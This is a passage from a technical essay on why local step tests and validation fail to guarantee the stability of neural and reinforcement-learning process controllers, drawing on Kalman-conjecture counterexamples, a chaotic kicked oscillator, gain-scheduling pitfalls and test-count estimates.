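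Ordinary validation did not reveal which critics would fail. The five decision-tree critics differed only in their random seed, and each explained between 99.26 and 99.27 percent of the variance in validation data. Without the penalty, one failed in all three of its runs, another failed once and the other three never failed. Part of the problem was that the validation data included records from the same runs as the training data, which made the check easier. In any case, neither set covered the states that the new controller later visited.

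One cause of such states was the accumulated error, which the decision-tree critics used as an input. During the logged start-ups, the PI controllers reached their actuator limits and stopped accumulating error. The learned controller did not reach the limits in the same way, so its accumulated error kept growing. Early in the run, the critic therefore received values that had never occurred at that stage in the logs, even though the plant, starting state and setpoint were all familiar.

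Controllers that left their training data did not always fail. With a weak penalty, the Gaussian process version spent 42 percent of its first 20 hours outside the data and still completed all 15 runs. A variant with a different Gaussian process and a strong penalty stayed inside the data for almost every step after the first 20 hours, but the temperature settled 2 K above its setpoint.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes in the plant or disturbances, and that they chose the penalty's strength using the same three noise sequences as the final results. The 15 successful runs are therefore evidence that the method tolerates differences in training and measurement noise, but not that it would tolerate a fouled cooling jacket or a different feed.

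### A heating network outside its simulator

A controller trained in simulation leaves its training conditions as soon as it runs a real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a deployment at the ETA Research Factory, a testbed at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's heating network has a boiler, two units that generate both heat and electricity, and tanks that store heat. Every three minutes, the learned controller decided which units to run and whether to charge or discharge the storage. The study compared it with the factory's existing rule-based controller.

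| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real network, rules | Real network, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time between stops, the measure of wear (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

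The simulation covered 90 days and the real trials covered three. In simulation, the learned controller did better than the rules on every measure except wear. In the real network, it did better only on emissions, and its temperature shortfall was more than three times that of the rules.

Lademann and colleagues attribute the lost performance largely to the simulator. Engineers had calibrated it against the real network, and its energy totals over two days were within 6 percent of the network's for electricity and 5 percent for gas. But several fitted parameters were at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the fitting was compensating for something the model described incorrectly.

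In both settings, the policy frequently switched the storage between charging and discharging and never used the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues suggest this happened because the policy lacked forecasts of prices and demand, and because its training put too little weight on later rewards. The policy still outperformed the rules in simulation despite these weaknesses, so they are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

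The real trials used the same pattern of heat demand, electrical load and factory operating mode for both controllers, but the starting storage temperatures could not be matched. With only three days of data, this could account for part of the difference between the controllers. The learned controller kept the network running stably, but conventional controllers still operated the pumps and valves, and the rule-based controller took over whenever a storage temperature went outside its limits. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the whole arrangement is stable than that the policy alone is.

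### Policies that kept working

Some learned controllers have coped well with conditions they never saw in training. In *Generalist AI Control*, Agyei and Sarhadi (2026) trained a single network to control 25 different systems, including vehicles, mechanical systems and chemical processes. It learned from 314,630 examples produced by linear controllers designed separately for each system. In simulation, it performed about as well as those controllers. It also coped with actuator limits, noise, disturbances and setpoint patterns that were absent from its training data.

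However, the set of plants stayed fixed. The network needs a label that identifies the system it is controlling, and Agyei and Sarhadi state that it cannot handle a system outside the training set. The linear teachers may help explain the result. A network that closely imitates a linear controller has nearly constant gains for that system, at least where it has training examples, and nearly constant gains allow a response to carry over to other conditions.

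Another encouraging result comes from physical hardware, though not from a process plant. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) describes a network that learned to keep an object floating in a magnetic field by imitating the manufacturer's controller. The network kept the object stable under an added weight, although no training example included one. It also did so at rotation angles 2.5 times larger than any in its training data, but with significantly greater position errors. At those angles, it would have passed an acceptance test for stability alone but might have failed one with a tight limit on error.

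### Gaps in the evidence

The process studies are not fully independent. The two *HOFLON* studies, the study of corrected actions and Bloor and colleagues' reactor study come from the same department at Imperial College London and share an author, Mehmet Mercangöz. Three of the four use versions of one polymer reactor model, so a weakness or a lucky feature of that model could affect all three.

None of these studies maps performance across an operating envelope. Bloor and colleagues tested one setpoint below the trained range and one above it, and changed the feed in a separate experiment. No study combined an unfamiliar setpoint with an unfamiliar feed, although a plant can easily encounter both on the same day. The offline studies ran many more trials, but those trials repeated transitions already in their logs.

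Separating the causes of failure also requires testing a fixed-gain controller at the same points, as Bloor and colleagues did, to show how much of the trouble comes from the plant. Detecting simulator error requires matched runs on the simulator and the real plant, from similar starting states. The heating network trial came close to this, but for only three days.

Félix-Arredondo and colleagues compared learned controllers with PID controllers using a design that would fill some of these gaps. They trained each learning method with 20 random seeds, because comparisons based on a few seeds are unreliable. In separate tests, they used plant parameters just outside the training range, setpoints up to 1.2 and stronger measurement noise. They report these results separately so that good performance inside the range cannot hide poor performance outside it. Similar tests on Bloor and colleagues'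 reactor could find the setpoint between 0.8 and 0.88 at which each controller becomes unstable.

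## Why passing at every operating point does not prove the whole range

Even with unlimited time for testing, passing a small step test at every operating point does not prove that a loop with a learned controller can move safely between those points. Testing every point does catch failures at conditions that would otherwise go untested. For example, it would have led to the rejection of the controller in the small loop with two added ReLU units, because any test at a setpoint above 70 °C shows the growing oscillation.

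### What a small test establishes

A small step test checks the loop's linearization, the linear model that approximates it near one steady state. In the small loop, this model multiplies any deviation by 0.4 at each sample. Most loops have several state variables, so the model multiplies a list of deviations by a matrix, whose eigenvalues take the place of the single factor. If all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, every deviation in the linear model dies out. By a standard theorem, small enough deviations in the nonlinear loop then die out too.

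The theorem does not give a figure for "small enough". *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode* (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, 2011) explains that a linear system with a stable steady state returns to it from every starting state, while a nonlinear system may return from only some. Those starting states make up the steady state's region of attraction, and a disturbance that pushes the system out of this region can prevent it from coming back.

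A different policy for the small loop shows how little the small tests reveal about this region. With e for the error r − y, let

u = r + 2e + 12 × [max(0, e − 10) − max(0, −e − 10)]

While the water is within 10 °C of its setpoint, the added units cancel and the policy is the original linear controller. Every small step test therefore gives the same perfect result at every setpoint. When the water is more than 10 °C too cold, an error of e becomes 24 − 2e at the next step. The same rule applies with the signs reversed when the water is too hot. The table gives the error after setpoint rises of three sizes, ignoring heater limits.

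| Sample | Rise of 5 °C | Rise of 20 °C | Rise of 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −16 | −26 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 3.2 | −32 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.28 | 40 |

Errors smaller than 24 °C die out, and larger ones grow. A heater limited to settings between 0 and 100 would prevent the growth here, but only because it is too weak to overshoot by much.

The small tests missed the problem because they all took place near steady states. A large step starts away from steady state, for example with water at 50 °C and a setpoint of 80 °C. The policy's local gain there is 14, above the loop's limit of 9. An engineer could find this gain by listing the network's linear regions, which suggests checking the local model at every combination of setpoint and temperature, steady or not, as a stronger repair.

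For a loop with one state variable, local tests are enough if they cover every water temperature at a given setpoint, not only the steady state. Each test gives a local factor, which is how much a small temperature difference is multiplied by after one sample. The difference between any two temperatures is multiplied by a factor between the smallest and largest local factors. If all the local factors stay below some fixed number less than 1 in size, the difference keeps shrinking, so every starting temperature leads to the same steady state.

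Few practical loops have only one state variable. The tank under its PID controller already has two, the temperature and the running sum of errors.

### Kalman's conjecture

In 1957 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman conjectured that a version of this argument holds for larger systems. He proposed that if a linear plant's closed loop is stable with every constant gain in a range, then it is also stable with any nonlinear controller whose slope stays in that range, and returns to its steady state from every starting point. If this were true, engineers could approve a neural policy that acts on one measurement by checking its local gains one at a time.

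According to *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture* (Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen, 2015), the Kalman conjecture is true for continuous-time systems with up to three state variables, and researchers have discussed counterexamples in larger systems since 1966. In discrete time, which is how a controller on a computer operates, the conjecture is true for one state variable and false for two.

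One of their counterexamples is simple enough to check by hand. The plant is

y(n+1) = 1.8 × y(n) − 0.81 × y(n−1) + u(n)

and the controller is u = −2.1 × y, limited to between −2.1 and 2.1. This is ordinary proportional control with a limited actuator. It is also exactly a network with two ReLU units.

The loop has only two local models. Inside the limits the gain is 2.1, and outside them it is zero. In both cases the eigenvalues are 0.9 in size, so each model on its own makes deviations die out at about 10 percent per sample. The loop is in fact stable with every constant gain from 0 up to 3.61. Even so, its behaviour depends on where it starts:

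| Sample | Small start | Larger start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.276 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.032 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −1.276 |
| 3 | −0.72 | −1.032 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 1.276 |
| 5 | 0.446 | 1.032 |

The sequence in the right-hand column repeats forever and is stable, so the loop returns to it after a slight disturbance. At this gain the cycle only slightly exceeds the controller's limit, and few starting states lead to it. But Heath and colleagues' formula gives such a cycle for every gain from about 2.03 up to 3.61, and at higher gains the cycle exceeds the limit by more.

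Another of their results concerns setpoint changes. For one class of plants with two state variables, the conjecture is true if the controller's response is symmetric, meaning that opposite errors produce equal and opposite actions, but it fails without that symmetry. In their example, the limits are −2 and 1, and one state variable cycles endlessly through about −2.40, 0.40 and 1.60. Cycles of this length disappear when the lower limit is closer to zero than about −1.59.

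Symmetric actuator limits become asymmetric when the operating point moves. The tank's heater runs at 50 percent to hold 60 °C, with equal room above and below. To hold 80 °C it runs at 75 percent, with 25 points of room above and 75 below. Heath and colleagues conclude that a stability proof for symmetric limits may not hold after a setpoint change or under a constant disturbance. Engineers could therefore prove that a loop returns to a setpoint in the middle of its range from every starting state, and still find a permanent oscillation at a setpoint near the edge.

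*Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) gives a procedure for building more such cases. It starts from a discrete-time plant and, if the plant's phase meets a certain condition, builds a nonlinear controller that makes the loop cycle. Dead time, which is common in process plants, also weakens the continuous-time result. *Phase limitations of multipliers at harmonics* (Heath, Carrasco and Zhang, 2021) gives a counterexample with a third-order plant and a delay.

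### A kicked oscillator

A loop that passes every local test can do something worse than cycle. Citro, Petrillo and Sornette (2026), in *Chaos without Local Spectral Instability in a Kicked Oscillator*, study a damped particle on a spring that receives a short push at regular intervals. The strength and direction of the push depend on the particle's position. When the pushes come a quarter of an oscillation apart, the scaled position y just before each push follows

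y(n+1) = 1.7076 × sin y(n) − 0.9 × y(n−1) + 1.885

Around any state, a small deviation d follows the local model

d(n+1) = t × d(n) − 0.9 × d(n−1), where t = 1.7076 × cos y(n)

The eigenvalues of this model are the solutions of z² − tz + 0.9 = 0. Since |t| never exceeds 1.7076, they are always a complex pair with magnitude √0.9, about 0.949. If any one of these local models applied forever, deviations would decay at about 5 percent per step.

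The constant 1.885 acts like a setpoint or a steady load. Each value of this constant gives exactly one steady state, and the local model there again has eigenvalues of size 0.949. If a tester swept the constant through its whole range and made a tiny disturbance at each value, every disturbance would die out at the same average rate.

Citro and colleagues then tried larger disturbances. With the constant at 1.885, they started the system from each state in an 81-by-81 grid, with both y(n−1) and y(n) between −4 and 5.

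| Long-run behaviour | Share of starting states |
|---|---|
| Settles at the steady state | 44.6% |
| Chaotic motion | 36.9% |
| Repeating cycles of 8, 16 or 24 steps | 18.4% |

Chaotic motion stays within bounds but never repeats, and tiny differences between two runs grow until the runs no longer resemble each other. The exact shares depend on the chosen square, and moving it by one unit changed the chaotic share by up to three percentage points.

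Citro and colleagues proved with computer-checked arithmetic that chaotic motion exists in this system. Their evidence that it also attracts nearby states comes from simulations in which 64 trajectories remained chaotic for 30 million steps each. Long runs are needed because chaos can be temporary. When the constant was 1.87 instead, 163 of 256 chaotic trajectories settled at the steady state within five million steps.

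### How stable models combine into growth

A matrix whose eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in magnitude eventually shrinks every deviation, but it can enlarge some of them first. Suppose the deviation was −1 at the previous step and is 1 now. The table shows how it changes under the local model with t = 1.7, under the local model with t = −1.7, and when the two models alternate. Both values of t occur in the oscillator.

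| Step | t = 1.7 | t = −1.7 | Alternating, 1.7 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | −0.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 0.46 | −5.32 |
| 3 | 3.64 | −0.06 | −11.38 |
| 4 | 3.03 | −0.31 | 24.14 |

When t stays at 1.7, the deviation more than triples before it starts to fall, and after 60 steps it is below 0.2. When the models alternate, each one increases the deviation that the other has just increased, and the deviation more than doubles at every step.

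Each local model moves a deviation around an ellipse while shrinking it, and the tilt of the ellipse depends on t. Every model shrinks every deviation by 5 percent, measured against that model's own ellipse. But a deviation that is short relative to one ellipse can be long relative to the next. If all the local models shrank deviations under one common measure of distance, no order of the models could produce growth. This property is called contraction, and local tests do not check for it. Miranda-Villatoro, Forni and Sepulchre (2017), in *Analysis of Lur'e dominant systems in the frequency domain*, note that all bounded trajectories of a contracting system converge to a single fixed point.

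Each state of the oscillator determines the next, so the steps cannot be arranged in the order that produces the most growth. Along the oscillator's chaotic path, t changes sign at about half of the steps, and small deviations grow by about 11 percent per step on average. Near the steady state, t stays at about −0.48, so the stretches never build up.

Citro and colleagues isolated the effect of order by recording 200,000 local models along the chaotic path and multiplying them in three different orders.

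| Order of the same local models | Average change in a deviation per step |
|---|---|
| As they occurred | +10.8% |
| Shuffled at random | +20.4% |
| Sorted by t | −5.1% |

A complete file of local test results would contain all of these models and would be identical in all three cases, so an engineer could not use it to tell a loop that settles from one that never does.

Testing every transition between two conditions would not prove stability across the whole range either. Citro and colleagues give three local models, with t equal to 0.1, 1.7076 and 1.7076. Repeating either neighbouring pair shrinks deviations, but repeating all three in turn multiplies a deviation by about 2.6 each cycle. The oscillator may never produce this sequence, but the example rules out any general proof that checks only pairs.

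The missing condition is also much stricter than stability requires. With the same damping, Citro and colleagues prove that every starting state leads to the steady state if the factor multiplying the sine is below 0.1. In their simulations, other lasting behaviour appeared only above about 0.36, and chaos only above about 1.26. Many loops that fail the condition therefore still settle.

### What an oscillator has in common with a neural controller

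The kicked oscillator is a mechanical system and contains no neural network. Nor has anyone built it yet, although Citro and colleagues propose doing so with a laser-cooled ion. It matters here because its equation has the same structure as a control loop. With v for the deviation from the steady state, the equation becomes

v(n+1) = 1.7076 × v(n) − 0.9 × v(n−1) − ψ(v(n))

The first two terms on the right describe a linear plant that is stable on its own. The function ψ converts the current measurement into an action, and the plant receives the negative of that action. Engineers call this arrangement a Lur'e system. A memoryless neural policy that acts on one measurement would take the place of ψ.

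The slope of ψ always lies between 0 and about 3.42, and the loop is stable with every constant gain from 0 to about 3.61. So the oscillator is another counterexample to Kalman's conjecture, this time with a smooth function and chaotic motion.

Citro and colleagues chose the function and its parameters to show the effect, and their work does not indicate how often training would produce a policy like ψ. But policies with more inputs or a memory include these simple ones as special cases, so local gains cannot provide a general guarantee for them either.

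### Warnings from gain scheduling

Control engineers faced this problem in gain scheduling long before they trained neural networks. In *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, Shamma and Athans say the method has succeeded in many applications, but warn that without further analysis it does not guarantee robustness, performance, or even basic stability.

*Gain Scheduling: Potential Hazards and Possible Remedies* (1992) gives the common advice as "schedule on a slow variable". Aircraft altitude and a plant's production rate usually change slowly enough, but a measured temperature or concentration may not, because it is part of the loop's own response.

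Koelewijn, Sales Mazzoccante and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Guaranteeing Asymptotic Stability in LPV Control of Nonlinear Systems*, examined what happens when the gains depend on the loop's own state. Their example plant, with state x, controller output u and load d, is

rate of change of x = −x − x³ + u + d

With r for the setpoint and z for the accumulated error, the controller is

u = (r − x) + (5 + 2x²) × z

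Its gain on the accumulated error therefore rises with x². Engineers often analyse such a loop by treating x² as an outside quantity, here anywhere between 0 and 9. At every fixed value, the loop is linear and stable, with no lasting error. Koelewijn and colleagues also found a single quadratic function of the state that decreases however fast the outside quantity varies, which proves that the loop is stable around zero when there is no setpoint or load.

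They then simulated the loop with a setpoint of 0.5. For loads near zero, x settled at the setpoint, but for loads of −7 and −8 it oscillated permanently, even though x² stayed between 0 and 9.

A short calculation shows why. To hold the setpoint against a load of −7, z has to be about 1.39. If x then rises slightly, the gain on z rises too, so the controller pushes x up further. In the full linearization, the coefficient that multiplies a deviation in x is

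−2 − 3x² + 4xz = −2 − 0.75 + 2.77 = +0.02

The loop is stable only if this coefficient is negative. An engineer who held x² fixed while linearizing would calculate −2.25 and conclude that the loop is stable. At zero load, z is only about 0.11, so the effect is too small to matter. The coefficient changes sign at a load of about −6.94, which agrees with the simulations.

In the general proof, moving the steady state away from zero adds a term to the quadratic function's rate of change, and this term can make the function increase. If the gains depend on something external that settles, such as the outdoor temperature, the term fades and the guarantee carries over to other steady states, but if they depend on the state, the term need not fade. For the example, Koelewijn and colleagues could confirm stability only for setpoints within about 0.8 of zero and loads within about 3.2, although the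 original analysis seemed to cover all of them.

Unlike the kicked oscillator, this loop would fail a small step test at a load of −7, because its actual local model there is unstable. The example therefore shows that applying a result from one steady state to another can mislead, as can analysing the loop with its gains held fixed. Both shortcuts are tempting for hybrid designs in which a neural network sets PID gains from the plant's current state. Checking that every possible PID setting is stable on its own has the same flaw, because it also holds the gains fixed.

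### The falling leaf

The F/A-18 Hornet, a US Navy fighter, shows how these limits can matter in a certified system. From the early 1980s, Hornets occasionally went out of control in a motion called the falling leaf, rolling and yawing back and forth as they dropped. The roll rate can reach 120 degrees per second in each direction, and the nose can point 70 degrees away from the direction of flight. According to *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, a preprint by Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, this motion destroyed several aircraft, and validation of the flight control law had not detected it. The Navy and Boeing revised the control law in 2001, and the revision suppressed the falling leaf in flight tests with aggressive manoeuvres.

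Validation normally combines linear analysis around many steady flight conditions with simulations of the full nonlinear equations. Chakraborty and colleagues later asked which methods could have distinguished the old control law from the new one. They covered linear methods in one paper and nonlinear methods in a companion paper with the same main title.

| Method | Old law compared with revised law |
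|---|---|
| Gain and phase margins | Similar |
| Structured singular value (μ) analysis | Revised law noticeably better |
| Region-of-attraction analysis | Revised law significantly better |

Gain and phase margins measure how much the loop's gain or timing can change before the linear model becomes unstable, and they gave little reason to prefer the revised law. The revised law did score better in the μ analysis, which tests the linear model against several simultaneous variations in the aircraft's dynamics, including coupling between its axes. But Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas could not reproduce the falling leaf with any of their linearized models, so it is hard to interpret a better μ score as protection against it.

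In the nonlinear paper, Chakraborty and colleagues estimated outer and inner limits for the region of attraction. For the outer limit, they simulated random starting states on the surface of a large ellipsoid around steady flight and shrank the ellipsoid by half a percent each time one diverged. For the inner limit, they searched for an energy-like function that decreases along every trajectory inside a smaller ellipsoid, which proves that all states in it return to steady flight.

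The linearization gives a first candidate for that function, but the region it proves safe is usually orders of magnitude smaller than the outer limit. The true safe region may be much larger than the linear model can prove. Searching over more complicated functions enlarges the proven region.

The aircraft evidence also has limits. Chakraborty and colleagues built their model from public flight data for a similar research aircraft and had no data on how the aerodynamics change with sideslip, an important part of the falling leaf. They also simplified both control laws. Engineers have often blamed poor aerodynamic models for missing the motion originally, so better nonlinear analysis of the models available in the 1980s might not have found it.

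### When slow changes make local tests enough

Engineers still use scheduled controllers successfully in aircraft, cars and process plants. This works because the local designs combine into a stable system if each local model is stable with some margin and the scheduling variable changes slowly enough for the loop to recover from one condition before it reaches the next.

Citro and colleagues derive an upper limit on the extra growth that a change in t can cause. For the oscillator's local models, deviations are therefore certain to shrink if t changes by less than about 0.02 per step on average. At that rate, crossing the full range of t, from −1.71 to 1.71, would take at least 170 steps, while a fixed local model halves a deviation in about 13. The limit is cautious, so faster changes may also be harmless. Sorting the recorded models by t kept the average change well below 0.02 per step,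 which is why the growth disappeared.

A production manager can meet a requirement that the operating point change slowly by adjusting the production rate over several hours. A neural policy's local gains, however, depend on the measured temperature, which can cross many of the policy's linear regions during a single step response. Operators can raise setpoints gradually, but they cannot slow down a disturbance. In the small loop, the burst of hot water that took the tank from 68 to 73 °C changed the policy's gain from 2 to 9.5 within one sample.

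## What a local test supports and how many are needed

Each local test of a learned policy is evidence about the conditions it covered, but even together the tests do not provide a guarantee. An engineer can rely on that evidence if any claim based on it states those conditions in full.

### How to word the claim

Suppose a neural policy controls the heated tank and has passed its step tests at 60 °C. The tests would support a claim like this: "Version 12 of the policy followed setpoint steps of 1, 2.5 and 5 °C in both directions, settling within 20 minutes and overshooting by no more than 0.2 °C. Each test started from rest at 60 °C, with inlet water at 20 °C and a tenth of the tank's contents replaced every minute."

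| Part of the claim | What the tester records | What ends the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Weights, input scaling, output limits, sampling interval | Retraining, or a change to any of these settings |
| Operating point | Setpoint, actuator position, and the policy's memory at the start | A start from any other condition |
| Steps | Every size and direction, and which input moved | Other sizes, the opposite direction, another input |
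| Plant conditions | Load, flow, feed, state of the equipment | Repairs, new parts, fouling, a different feed |
| Response | Measured values, tolerances, length of the recording | A stricter requirement, or a longer period of interest |

The claim lists the tested steps because "up to 5 °C" would include steps that nobody tested. Small steps are not always safer than large ones. The sticking steam valve in the earlier example responded at once to a 5 °C step but did not respond to a 1 °C step for ten minutes.

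Input scaling is easy to overlook because it is not part of the network. Suppose the policy in the small loop with two added ReLU units receives the setpoint and temperature as percentages of the thermometer's range, 0 to 100 °C. A technician then changes the range to 0 to 90 °C. A temperature of 63 °C now arrives as 70, so the added units switch on at 63 °C instead of 70 °C. The loop used to settle smoothly at 65 °C, but deviations there now grow by about 31 percent per sample. The same change would raise a linear controller's gains by 11 percent at every temperature, and an engineer could calculate the effect from the old test.

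Retraining can cause failures in conditions where the old version passed. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) retrained a policy for a simulated two-legged robot on its own recorded crashes, making very small adjustments to the weights. They made six retrained versions, each using crashes found by a different testing method, and ran them on the same 1,000 random conditions. Each version had new faults in between 0.9 and 2.0 percent of the conditions. One version's failure rate rose from 1.6 to 1.9 percent, and most of those failures were new, even though repeating the search that had supplied its crashes found 41.5 percent fewer crashes.

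Test logs from earlier versions of a policy also become outdated. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 5,162 road layouts from the training log of a simulated self-driving car and reran them with the finished policy. The result changed for 10 percent of the layouts, with 291 going from pass to fail and 227 from fail to pass. Chance explains some of these changes, because the same layout can give different results in two runs. In a simulated parking task, only 2 percent of the results changed.

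Modifying the plant has a similar effect, and other branches of engineering already plan for it. Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016), in *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, note that engineers should repeat an aircraft's ground vibration test after each structural modification. They report that such a test takes nine days for the Airbus A350.

### Checking for local linearity

To predict the response to a 3 °C step from the recorded response to a 5 °C step, the engineer has to know that the loop is close to linear around that operating point. The engineer can check this with four more tests: a step half as large, a step twice as large, a step in the opposite direction, and the original step combined with a step in another input.

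The table applies these checks to the small loop with two added units, at rest at 67 °C. The original test raises the setpoint by 2 °C. The other input is a load that adds 1.2 °C to the water at every sample and would also raise the temperature by 2 °C on its own. All values are changes from 67 °C at the first three samples.

| Test | Prediction from superposition | Actual response |
|---|---|---|
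| Original, +2 °C | – | 1.2, 1.68, 1.87 |
| Halved, +1 °C | 0.6, 0.84, 0.94 | 0.6, 0.84, 0.94 |
| Reversed, −2 °C | −1.2, −1.68, −1.87 | −1.2, −1.68, −1.87 |
| Doubled, +4 °C | 2.4, 3.36, 3.74 | 3.9, 4.11, 3.88 |
| Setpoint +2 °C with the load | 2.4, 3.36, 3.74 | 2.4, 3.36, 3.20 |

The doubled step fails immediately because the new setpoint is above 70 °C. In the combined test, the setpoint is 69 °C, and the first two readings match the prediction exactly. The water then passes 70 °C, and the temperature's unit switches on. The loop ends up swinging permanently between about 69.96 and 70.58 °C instead of settling at 71 °C, although it handles each of the two steps perfectly when they are applied separately.

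These checks support predictions only within the range they cover. If the original step had been 1 °C, the doubled step would have been 2 °C and all the setpoint checks would have passed. The engineer could then have used superposition for setpoint steps of up to 2 °C from 67 °C, but not for larger ones. A failed check means that the engineer cannot calculate one response from another. The policy may still be a good controller, because a nonlinear loop can respond well to every step.

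Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) describe the general approach, metamorphic testing, in *Gimitest*. A tester who does not know the correct output for an input may still know how a change in the input should change the output. They stress that satisfying such relations is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. They note that many such relations reveal few faults because they check something trivial or tolerate too much deviation.

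On a real plant, the tolerance has to allow for noise. The simplest way to measure noise is to repeat the same step several times and see how much the records differ. A departure from superposition clearly larger than these differences is evidence of nonlinearity.

Schoukens and colleagues describe a more efficient method based on frequencies. Once a linear system has settled, its output contains only the frequencies in its input, while a nonlinear system also creates new ones. If the output is the cube of the input, for example, a sine wave also produces a wave at three times its frequency. The tester applies a repeating signal that leaves out certain frequencies, then looks for them in the output. Noise differs from one repetition to the next, but the nonlinear effects repeat, so a single experiment can separate the two.

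One example of the method uses the air supply of a diesel engine running at one speed and fuel setting. The nonlinear part of the response was about a tenth of the linear part, so an engineer could still design a linear controller for that setting by allowing for model errors of up to 10 percent. The test signals' amplitude was only 0.7 percent of the actuators' maximum positions, so this result applies to very small movements.

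### The best linear approximation

If a loop is slightly nonlinear, a linear model may still be useful. The best linear approximation is the linear model whose output has the smallest mean squared difference from the real system's output for a given kind of random input, so the same system can have a different best linear approximation for each kind of input.

The small loop's policy shows how much this can matter. Hold the setpoint at 68 °C and let the temperature vary evenly around 68 °C. The straight line that best fits the heater setting then has these gains:

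| Temperature range | Best-fitting gain |
|---|---|
| 66 to 70 °C | 2.0 |
| 64 to 72 °C | 3.2 |
| 58 to 78 °C | 4.6 |

The fitted gains of 3.2 and 4.6 are correct averages over the ranges that produced them, but the policy's actual gain is 2 below 70 °C and 9.5 above it. An engineer who used 4.6 would calculate that each sample multiplies a deviation by 0.8 − 0.2 × 4.6 = −0.12 and conclude that the loop settles almost at once, when in fact deviations grow above 70 °C.

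Schoukens and colleagues demonstrated the same limit on an electronic circuit that imitates a spring which stiffens as it stretches. They fitted a linear model to the circuit's response to random signals of constant strength, and the model predicted that response reasonably well. They then applied a signal that slowly grew stronger, and the prediction errors became very large once it exceeded the strength used for fitting. They conclude that such a model is reliable only under the conditions used to fit it.

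Its error estimates were unreliable even under those conditions. When the model was fitted to ten separate records, the results varied about one and a half times as much as linear theory predicted. The theory treats everything the model cannot explain as noise unrelated to the input, but here most of it was a nonlinear effect of the input.

They advise using test signals that match the strength and frequency content of the signals the system will receive later, and repeating the measurements with different amplitudes and offsets. A linear model fitted to 1 °C steps could therefore mislead operators who usually move the tank's setpoint by 10 °C.

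### How the number of tests grows

The number of tests an engineer needs depends on what they already know about the response. If the response is known to be affine, very few tests are enough. The tank's temperature after one minute is an affine function of its present temperature, the inlet temperature and the heater power. This function has four unknowns, a constant and three slopes, so four independent noise-free measurements determine it.

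The engineer could measure the result with water at 60 °C, inlet water at 20 °C and 50 percent power, then raise each variable by one unit in turn. The four results are 60, 60.9, 60.1 and 60.08 °C, which give slopes of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.08. These slopes predict the result for every other combination. The measurements have to be independent, so changing only the heater power three times would not give the other two slopes.

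Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, compare a linear model to a flat plane, which a few points determine, and a nonlinear model to a curved surface. Measurements of the curved surface give no information about its shape outside the area they cover. They therefore advise engineers not to extrapolate unless physical knowledge indicates what shape the surface should have.

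An engineer who knows how quickly the response can change can learn more from each test. Suppose that changing any or all of the conditions by up to 1 percent of their range changes the response by at most 5 percent, and that the engineer wants to know the response everywhere to within 5 percent. Each test then covers all conditions within 1 percent of the tested point in every variable. This is 2 percent of each variable's range, so covering the whole range takes 50 points per variable. The last column of the table assumes half an hour per test.

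| Variables | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 hours |
| 2 | 2,500 | 52 days |
| 3 | 125,000 | 7 years |
| 6 | about 16 billion | about 900,000 years |

No arrangement of the test points can reduce these numbers. With fewer tests, some conditions would be more than 1 percent away from every tested point, and the response there could be off by more than 5 percent without exceeding the sensitivity limit. Tightening the tolerance to 2.5 percent would double the number of points per variable, so three variables would require a million tests.

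The sensitivity limit has to come from knowledge of the policy and the plant, because a finite set of tests cannot rule out a sharp change between two test points. The limit also has to apply to the whole response. If each sample can multiply a small difference by 1.1, thirty samples can multiply it by about 17, so a low limit for one sample may still allow large changes later in the response.

Memory also adds to the count. In a linear loop, convolution gives each past input one weight. A Volterra series extends this to nonlinear systems by also giving a weight to each product of two past inputs, then to each product of three, and so on. *Regularized Nonparametric Volterra Kernel Estimation* (2018) gives a formula for the number of weights. For n past inputs, there are n weights at first order, n(n+1)/2 at second order and n(n+1)(n+2)/6 at third order.

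| Past inputs | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 4,960 |
| 120 | 120 | 7,260 | 295,240 |

The two rows show the ends of the usual range for dynamic matrix control, which needs only the first-order column. *A novel Multiplicative Polynomial Kernel for Volterra series identification* (2019) expresses the same count as a binomial coefficient and notes that it grows rapidly with both memory and order.

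One long, varied record can determine many of these weights, so they do not each need a separate test. With 30 past inputs and terms up to third order, the record needs at least 5,456 samples, one for each weight and one for the constant. At one sample per minute, collecting them takes almost four days.

The harder problem is that the engineer has to assume third order is enough. A ReLU corner is not a polynomial, so products of two or three inputs can only approximate it. Schoukens and colleagues add that a Volterra series always turns a repeating input into an output with the same period, so it cannot describe chaotic motion. For the same reason, it cannot reproduce the small loop's permanent swings at a constant setpoint of 80 °C, however many weights it has.

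### What random passes establish

An engineer can avoid these large numbers by asking how often the policy fails instead of how it responds in every condition. If the engineer chooses the test conditions at random and the policy fails in a fraction p of all conditions, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ.

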